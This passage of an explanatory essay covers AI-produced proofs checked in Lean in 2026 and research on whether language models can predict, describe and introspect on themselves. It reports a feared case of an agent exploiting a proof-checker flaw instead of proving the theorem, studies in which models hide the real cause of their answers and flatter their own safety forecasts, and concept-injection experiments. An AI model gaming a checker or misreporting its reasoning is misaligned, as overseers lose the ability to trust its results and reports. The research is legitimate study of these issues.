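Alpöge gave one example of Claude's contribution, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One proof, due to Sergei Stepanov, builds a function with zeros of high multiplicity, which are points where the function and many of its derivatives are all zero. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a derivative, so the method seemed not to carry over. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to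 *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links.

This meets the test for the insight claim, which required a main idea that experts had looked for and missed. But the machine did not work alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. One could credit Alpöge with the decisive insight because of the choice of setting, but Alpöge attributed much of the later invention to Claude.

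### Checking 17 million lines

Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only a proof in the language Lean, about 17 million lines long, which no one could have checked by reading.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four findings. The library's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, and experts had vetted it beforehand. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

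*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Gödel's second theorem limits the last of the four checks. Lean accepts a proof if a small program called the kernel accepts it, and a mistake in the kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such mistakes in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to, but the worry led him to write a checker that comes with a proof of its reliability.

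That proof of reliability assumes set theory. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a proof that the checker never accepts a contradiction also proves that the logic it checks is consistent, and a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This limit did not delay the mathematicians, who relied on a different system and on several programs that were unlikely to share a mistake.

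Understanding the proof took longer. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which is more than 200 times shorter than the original and passed the same kinds of check. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements that it does not prove, so readers must still rely on the Lean code for those.

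In 2018, in the debate about Lucas, Koellner gave Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a system that nobody knew to be consistent. This result, a proof about the zeta function, has since shown that it is consistent. Understanding Gödel's theorem did not help mathematicians learn this at all, as one would expect from Putnam's objection to Lucas.

### Two results with less human guidance

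Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof makes it hard to say how much insight came from the machine. The machine's contribution is clearer in a result of 2 December on the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) introduces the problem through the finite-dimensional case, in which every linear transformation of a complex space maps some line into itself. Such a line is an example of an invariant subspace, and mathematicians use these subspaces to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space, the most natural infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space, also maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space.

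In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no invariant subspace of the required kind, but only on a wider class of spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. The question remained open for Hilbert space until an internal Claude model found an operator there with no such subspace, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation in a five-page paper.

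The Lean version is short too, at under 4,000 lines. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt it from the source files and ran it through three separate checkers. The website also confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert space. When it deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the claim false, Lean rejected the proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation of the proof for human readers.

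In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville had each posted a paper wrongly arguing the opposite, that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Anyone who thinks mathematicians perceive mathematical truth in a way that machines cannot has to explain why these specialists got the answer wrong when a program got it right.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October contradicted a much more widely held belief. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Given *n* switches and a list of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three named switches is in its stated position, the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but all still took exponential time, and the hypothesis was that every method must. Researchers had relied on it for years to argue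 that other problems are hard.

OpenAI released an AI-made refutation on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People checked and simplified the results.

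Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis answers the suspicion that AI systems were solving only the famous problems that happened to suit them, because people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI more often than any other problem. Forecasters did not regard it as easy for machines. Shortly before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still put a solution at about 2035, and as recently as July its estimate had been in the 2040s.

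Not all of the year's large proofs are evidence of insight. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude also produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than Shankar's or Paulson's software could have done without a person writing out the lemmas. But the main ideas were already in print, because Andrew Wiles had found a proof in the 1990s.

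### Asking models about Gödel

None of these results shows that a model grasps Gödel's reasoning in particular. Slebioda (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, looked at this more directly by comparing how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to Gödelian questions and reasoning tasks. She concluded that whether AI systems might be conscious remains unresolved.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns consciousness, and a model could reason correctly about incompleteness whether or not it is conscious. The three models are also at least a year older than those that produced the proofs of late 2026. We can learn little from a model's good explanation of Gödel's theorem, because the model may have read thousands of others.

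A more revealing test would use systems where the familiar slogan "the Gödel sentence is true but unprovable" fails, such as Frege's inconsistent system or arithmetic without multiplication. Both are in the literature, so an examiner would do better to invent a new system, perhaps with a hidden contradiction, and see whether the model addresses consistency before labeling the Gödel sentence true.

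The philosopher Theodor Nenu has proposed testing whether a machine can tutor people in metamathematics, the study of formal systems and what they can prove. The test adapts Peter Millican's Tutoring Test, a variant of Turing's imitation game in which the machine has to help someone understand an advanced academic subject. Nenu argues that a machine that passed would genuinely understand Gödel's results, especially if it could also sustain long conversations with experts in logic. He was writing when AI had begun to solve olympiad geometry problems, and he expected suitable chatbots in the near future. He thinks that once they exist, it will be obvious that the Lucas–Penrose argument depends on sleight of hand, even to people who cannot say exactly where the trick is.

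Tutoring is a good test because memorised explanations are rarely enough. If a student says that a system could escape incompleteness by adding its Gödel sentence as an axiom, the tutor has to see why this is tempting, explain the mistake and respond to the student's next argument. An expert can expose a tutor who is only reciting by repeatedly changing the example.

The student in the test could also ask whether the Gödel sentence of some complicated program is true. A good tutor would give Putnam's answer, that it is true if the program is consistent. If Lucas is right that people have an advantage here, it should show up at this point in the conversation, but it is hard to see what that advantage would be.

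A pass would still not refute Lucas, because a tutor that explains other systems' Gödel sentences has not proved its own. Not everyone would accept that good tutoring shows understanding, either. The standard objection is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese gives sensible Chinese answers by following written rules for matching symbols. Nenu's argument is strongest against someone who thinks that understanding Gödel affects what a mathematician can say and do.

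### Penrose's chess positions

Penrose once offered a test that depended on behaviour. In *Shadows of the Mind* he printed a chess position in which Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but an unbroken wall of pawns keeps Black's pieces out. White can draw by moving the king back and forth behind the wall. Deep Thought, the strongest chess computer of its day and the forerunner of Deep Blue, played White and captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game. Penrose took this as a sign that the machine calculated without understanding, since any human player can see what the wall is for.

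In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute publicised a similar problem. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns. The queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns, and all three bishops move only on dark squares, so White's king is safe as long as it stays on light ones. Chess programs typically evaluated the position as winning for Black. A program could still hold the draw by avoiding an immediate loss, but its evaluation did not reflect the draw, which a person can see at a glance.

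Programs that learn for themselves have since solved such positions. Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a group of AlphaZero chess players to play in different styles and let the group choose among their ideas. They reported in *Diversifying AI* (2023) that the group solved twice as many challenging puzzles as a single AlphaZero, including Penrose's positions. Penrose had found a real weakness, which lasted for decades in programs that could beat any human. But it came from particular methods of search and evaluation, and a different program overcame it without any process that no computer can carry out.

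Penrose still holds the underlying view. Slebioda, citing a 2025 work by Kawecki, reports Penrose's position that people go beyond fixed rules by understanding *why* the rules are true, and that understanding something means being conscious of it. On this view, AI lacks a conscious grasp of the rules, whatever problems it solves.

### Insight, understanding and output

The forecast about research mathematics has failed. Mathematicians are still at work, but machines now share the ability that Gödel thought they lacked. Nagel and Newman's doubts were about machines with fixed built-in rules, which arguably do not include a language model that learned from vast amounts of text. The 2026 results count against Penrose if research needs the understanding he describes.

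These results do not affect the incompleteness theorems, and the way the results were checked shows why. All three have proofs in Lean, so a program that only printed Lean's theorems, one after another, would eventually reach each of them, though not in the lifetime of the universe. The difficulty was finding the proofs among an enormous number of useless ones, and the incompleteness theorems imply nothing about who will be good at that.

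Penrose was most interested in a different achievement, recognising that a whole system of axioms is sound and so being entitled to go beyond it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from standard axioms does not test that. But Penrose also argued that evolution gave people one general ability to understand, which happened to work for mathematics. If finding the idea behind a hard proof is part of that ability, computers now have a good deal of it. If it isn't, the ability that sets people apart matters less in mathematics than he suggested.

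Penrose can also say that Claude proved these theorems without understanding any of them. More theorems can't disprove this, but the reply weakens his argument from Gödel, which tries to show that people can establish some P-sentence that a given machine cannot. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, and people had failed to establish it for 167 years. If a machine can do so without understanding, then understanding does not determine which P-sentences a mathematician can establish, at least in the cases anyone has been able to compare. Penrose would then have to look for the difference between people and machines among truths that neither has yet proved.

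## Evidence on whether models can predict and describe themselves

A model that can prove a famous theorem may still be poor at predicting its own output. Logic rules out a correct prediction only when the prediction is given to a program built to do something else, so only experiments can show how well a particular language model predicts and describes itself. The results also bear on the loosest informal claim, that no system can model itself usefully.

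### Knowing what one knows

In 2022, Hofstadter wrote that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. That same year, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, tested something close to that claim. Before answering a factual question, the models estimated how likely they were to get it right. Such estimates are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that, for example, it correctly answers 70 per cent of the questions to which it gave a 70 per cent chance.

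A model could estimate its own accuracy well by knowing which kinds of question are hard, which an outsider could learn too. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to check whether the estimates reflect self-knowledge. Researchers can test whether the estimates stay calibrated on a very different set of questions, and several studies have found some evidence that they do. Researchers can also train another model to predict which questions the original model will get right. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with models at about the level of GPT-3, and Binder and colleagues call the results mixed but generally positive for self-knowledge.

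How well later models judge their own knowledge seems to depend heavily on the form of the question. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows up a finding that models were poor at judging whether they knew short-answer facts but better with hard multiple-choice science questions. To find out why, the experimenters swapped the formats, and found that the results depended mostly on the format rather than the subject. The models apparently base much of their confidence on recognising something in the options, and have a weaker sense of what they could recall without help.

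A model that detects it lacks an answer can still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens with a test called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the test calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The rate varies widely between models.

These differences probably reflect caution as much as self-knowledge. A model that declined every question would score zero even if it knew nothing about itself, and one that always answered would score 100 per cent even if it could tell which of its answers were guesses. Separating caution from self-knowledge also requires counting the questions that a model declined but would have got right.

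### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Privileged access requires information about oneself that an outside observer who sees the same inputs and outputs lacks. Being right about oneself is not enough, because an acquaintance could be right about the same thing. Someone who is always late, for example, may know it only because others have complained.

Binder and colleagues devised what has become the standard test. They record how a model behaves and train it to answer questions about that behaviour. They then train a different model on the same records and compare how well the two predict the first model's behaviour on tasks that neither saw in training. If the first model has no source of information about itself beyond the records, it should not consistently predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

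The model has to predict a property of an answer it has not given. For example, it might see the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of its continuation. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions are about whether the model would continue a series with an even number, or choose the more profitable of two business decisions. The model has to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The researchers then run it on the original prompt to see what it actually does.

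Before training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. After about 30,000 training examples, Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 per cent to 36.6 per cent. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself.

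In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another company's model. They gave it no new information about what it would now say in hypothetical cases. Its self-predictions still matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7 per cent, so they were not based only on what it had learned about itself earlier.

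Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would say and then identifying the property in question. This would explain why the same training failed for long answers, since a model can perhaps work out one word internally but not a whole story. The models could not beat the simple guessing strategy at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response.

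The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a hint or a challenge from the user would sway the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's past behaviour, predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

#### The similarity objection

A model may predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because it resembles itself most, even if it has no access to its own internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this kind of objection to Binder's test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A fair test would compare how well a model predicts itself with how well a nearly identical model predicts it.

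One study tested 21 open models, some of which had the same design but were trained from different random starting points. For pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature, it measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other. It also asked each model directly, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If models consult their own probabilities when they answer, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

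The models' answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Similarity between models explained any advantage a model had in matching its own probabilities. A second experiment gave the same result. It used 4,000 choices between two possible next words, half of them in nonsense sentences or random strings of words where neither choice was correct.

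This is good evidence that a model's grammatical judgements are a poor guide to its probabilities, which matters to linguists who question models as they would native speakers. It has a weakness as a test of self-knowledge, because the questions were about English. Someone asked which sentence is better English will think about grammar, and has no reason to estimate how likely they would be to say each one. Song and colleagues also didn't train the models to predict themselves, and Binder's models did badly before they had that training.

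The objection to Binder's experiment still stands because Binder and colleagues did not compare models with very similar ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so better than other models trained to explain them, even more capable ones. But it also found that the more alike two models were, the better one could explain the other. The interpretation in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) seems the most sensible. On this interpretation, models predict themselves better than other models do because each has access to its own learned concepts, but the experiments do not show that a model examines its own processing.

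#### Newer tests

Introspect-Bench, which Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, introduced, tests models without training them to predict themselves. It has 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give, such as the third.
- It predicts how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, without doing the reasoning.
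- It reads one of its own answers and picks out which of several similar questions produced it.
- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

On average, a model did better than other models at these tasks when its own behaviour was the target. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. In the ethical dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has an immediate preference between the two options, which can differ from the choice it reaches after reasoning. When Naphade and colleagues asked it to predict that later choice, its prediction was closer to the eventual result than its immediate preference was, so it could partly predict how reasoning would change its choice.

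The benchmark deserves some caution. Nearly every model scored above 90 per cent on the secret-word task, so the task does little to distinguish between them. According to the main text, models predict up to their tenth word, but the appendix mentions only the first three. Naphade and colleagues also did not compare each model with very similar models, so the similarity objection applies to their results too.

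Other recent studies have reached different conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations by outside models that had seen only the inputs and outputs. In every family of models tested, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do, even when the outside model was stronger. Models that reason in writing might have this advantage because they had seen their own notes, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such notes, had it too.

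Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. A Gemma model, for instance, misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of the code's two parameters. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models got much better at this, including with kinds of prompt they had not trained on. But when two small models were each trained on records of both models' behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

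Small models may lack the ability, as GPT-3.5 seemed to, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because larger models also fail some of these tests. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, no better than they predict other models'.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

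In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as writing insecure code, without ever describing the habit. When asked about themselves, the models could often describe it, for example by saying that the code they wrote was insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on smaller open models to see how little training was enough. One model learned to choose risky gambles over safe rewards, and another to write code with security flaws. A third played Make Me Say, a game in which it had to get the other person to say a secret word without saying the word itself. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They asked the model trained on the game which word it wanted the user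 to say.

With only a very small adjustment to one layer of each network, the model correctly described its habit in all its answers about risk and 85 per cent of its answers about code. For the game, it did so in 66 per cent of its answers when the secret word was "ring" and 56 per cent when it was "spring". Bozoukov and colleagues got almost the same results without the adjustment by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity.

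This suggests a modest explanation. If training gives the model a constant push towards risk, the push will make it choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The description is accurate because it has the same cause as the habit, but the model need not have observed its own choices. Song and colleagues suggest another possibility for the code experiment, that the model's original training text already linked unsafe code with people's admissions of having written it.

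The patterns for risk and for insecure code were also almost unrelated. When the researchers applied the pattern for one subject to the other, the model described its habit correctly in only 10 to 22 per cent of its answers. Bozoukov and colleagues therefore doubt that the models have one general ability to observe themselves. Even so, the models did more than repeat what people have written about AI, because they reported facts about themselves that appeared in no document.

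### Sentences that refer to themselves

Gödel's construction and Kleene's theorem make self-reference easy for programs, but language models have had trouble with a simpler kind. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024), named after a book by Hofstadter, tested them on 200 pairs of self-referential sentences. One begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The correct ending is "is", because the first "is" becomes the penultimate word when another word is added. A tempting wrong answer is "sentence", which was the penultimate word before the addition.

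In January 2024, most models scored close to 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. GPT-4 was the only one consistently above chance, scoring between 59 and 66 per cent depending on the method. Untrained people scored between 89 and 93 per cent.

Self-reference was only part of the difficulty. Thrush and colleagues rewrote about half of the examples so that each sentence described "the following sentence" instead of itself. Most models still performed at about chance, and GPT-4 improved clearly on only one measure, by 12 percentage points. Some of GPT-4's errors were miscounts. For example, given a sentence in which every word appeared twice except the last two, it answered that every word was repeated.

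These scores are nearly three years old and a poor guide to current models. Larger models were already doing better than smaller ones, and a model that can run a short program can count words exactly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) still lists how well models understand self-referential language as a research question. The 2024 failures were not good evidence of a limit on machines in principle, because the models failed almost as badly at describing other sentences.

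### Forecasting one's own conduct

Developers would most like a model to tell them how it will behave in situations they cannot easily test, such as whether it will lie under pressure or misuse a tool. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such forecasts with measured behaviour in nine sets of tests. They used nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of the nine both with and without written reasoning. In one set of tests, a user challenged a correct answer, and they measured how often the model abandoned it in each of many academic subjects. A good forecast would identify the subjects in which the model gives way most often.

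| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
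| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' forecasts from a bare description were almost useless, but more information improved them. Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not make its answers more accurate, and other models' forecasts about themselves matched its behavior better than its own did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models apply to themselves a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants. The newest models in the study had a somewhat better theory but no detectable advantage in self-knowledge, although the data could not exclude a small one.

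Largely the same subjects are hard for different models, but models differ a great deal in how they follow rules when acting as agents, and the forecasts did not reflect these differences.

The models' predictions were also biased in their own favour. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0 per cent of the time in every subject, but it did abandon some.

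Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models learned to forecast the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their forecasts partly described the models as they had been before training. This is the same problem as in MacKay's breakfast example. Repeating the training might make the forecasts match the behaviour, as successive corrections did with the beach forecast, but that depends on how the model responds to each round.

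Binder's results plausibly differ because a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt may already contain the next word it would write, and training can teach the model to report something about that word. But a tendency to give way under pressure shows up only across many conversations. No single pass through the network needs to represent it, so there may be nothing there for the model to report. To test the separate question of whether models can detect what is in their internal activity at a given moment, researchers put a known concept there and ask the model about it.

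These findings still refute the loose claim that no system can model itself usefully. After training, Llama correctly predicted about three times in four whether a hint or a challenge would sway it, often enough to be useful for choosing which of its answers to recheck. GPT-4o could predict Llama equally well, but a self-model can be useful without being better than an outsider's. The findings do not contradict Hayek's and Popper's narrower claims, because no model comes close to explaining itself completely or predicting itself with certainty.

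The evidence also counts against Lucas's claim that a machine needs an extra part to take its own performance into account. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested made somewhat better forecasts when they could read their own records, with no change to their programs. A different model that read the same records did better still, so the useful information was in the records.

Minsky expected machines to describe themselves from a simplified and fallible self-model, and this prediction has held up well. An assistant's claim that it would never give in to pressure is a fair example. Developers have to test the assistant under pressure to find out whether the claim is true.

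## Evidence on whether models can detect their own internal states

A model that misjudges how it will behave under pressure might still report accurately on what it is computing at the moment. It might also make up a plausible explanation, as models clearly do in some cases. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

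A model's explanation of its answer can also leave out the real cause. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, but in their written reasoning they gave other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning about a quarter of the time. These results may not hold for current models.

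People also give false accounts of their own reasoning. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described many examples in 1977. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. These shoppers still had some self-knowledge, so one false account of its own reasoning doesn't show that a mind has none.

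The experiment worked because the psychologists had arranged the real cause and could compare it with what people said. Researchers can do this more directly with a language model by putting a known state into the network and asking the model about it.

### Injecting a concept

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed these numbers by a method called concept injection:

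1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. Add the bread pattern to the activations at the same layer while the model reads the question and answers it.

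The text is the same with or without the injection, so someone reading it could not detect the injection. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes answers in which the model writes "bread" for no apparent reason and then infers the injection from its own words.

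Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Weak injections usually went undetected, and very strong ones dominated the answer. With the pattern for "vegetables", for example, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the model denied detecting a thought, but its answer showed the thought's influence. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

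Lindsey tested whether injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no. The model did not say yes any more often. Another test examined whether the model claimed a detection only because doing so gave it an opening to mention the injected concept, such as bread. The prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still reported the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

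The success rate depends heavily on whether the model is told what to look for. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20 per cent of the time without injection and 42 per cent with it, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

Other Claude models did worse than Opus 4 and 4.1, and the more capable of them did not reliably do better. Some versions trained to refuse fewer requests often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, did no better than chance.

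### Disowned words and thoughts on request

Lindsey also tested whether models use such information without being asked to introspect. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the experimenter wrote an answer, such as "bread", for it. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

The experimenter then reran the conversation, injecting the bread pattern while the model read the sentence, before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 now denied having meant the word much less often. Injecting a different concept did not have this effect, nor did injecting bread after the word had appeared. The model had apparently compared the word with its own earlier activations as well as with the text. Its judgement that it had meant the word depended on a real internal state, but it invented a reason for having thought of bread, much as the shoppers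 had invented their explanations.

This test worked best when the injection was slightly past the middle of the network, whereas detecting an injected thought worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey therefore suspects that several narrow mechanisms produce these results, and found no evidence of one general ability to inspect activations.

Models also have some control over their internal states. When Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence, its activations matched the aquarium pattern more closely than when it was told not to think about them. Even then, they matched it somewhat, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspection, since an instruction can change a state that the model never examines.

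### An altered state or an odd input?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such experiments show less than they seem to. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning that clues in the input are not enough to produce the report. It must also represent something about its own state, not merely react to it. Few people would say a program was introspecting if it printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, even though it could detect injections reliably.

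Some earlier experiments fail the condition of privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, apparently by detecting its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the representations of the words before any layer of the network had processed them. The classifiers matched or beat the model. When Singh and colleagues chose labels that still depended on the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

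They found the same problem in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a fact when the prompt contradicts it. A classifier given only the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome" for a prompt claiming that the capital of France is Rome, did as well as the models.

Lindsey's experiment does require privileged access, because the injection doesn't change the text. But "something is unusual" and "someone has altered my activations" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd, without identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated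 the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This narrows Lindsey's result but does not overturn it. A model that confuses an injection with a strange prompt may still have detected an unusual state, just as a person with ringing in the ears hears something even if they can't tell whether the sound comes from the room. In Lindsey's trials, the only unusual thing was inside the network. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that models lack the ability, and they could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

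Models also seem poor at identifying what they have detected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3 235B detected an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14 per cent at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

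The timing suggests that the model detects first and guesses afterwards. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while right ones could take more than 40. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection as the model began to answer, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially with injections in later layers. The continuing injection had apparently been pushing the right word into the answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people detect that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

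They also found that injection made Qwen somewhat credulous. At one setting, it said in 29 per cent of its answers that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so credulity explains only some of its detections.

### How the network produces a report

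In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could locate an injected concept, a task in which a tendency to say yes does not help. They put ten labelled words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". Three small open models averaged between 44 and 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten words. Random patterns of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not simply responding to a large disturbance.

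These scores are inflated because the researchers kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The Llama model also named a place in more than a third of the trials in which nothing was injected.

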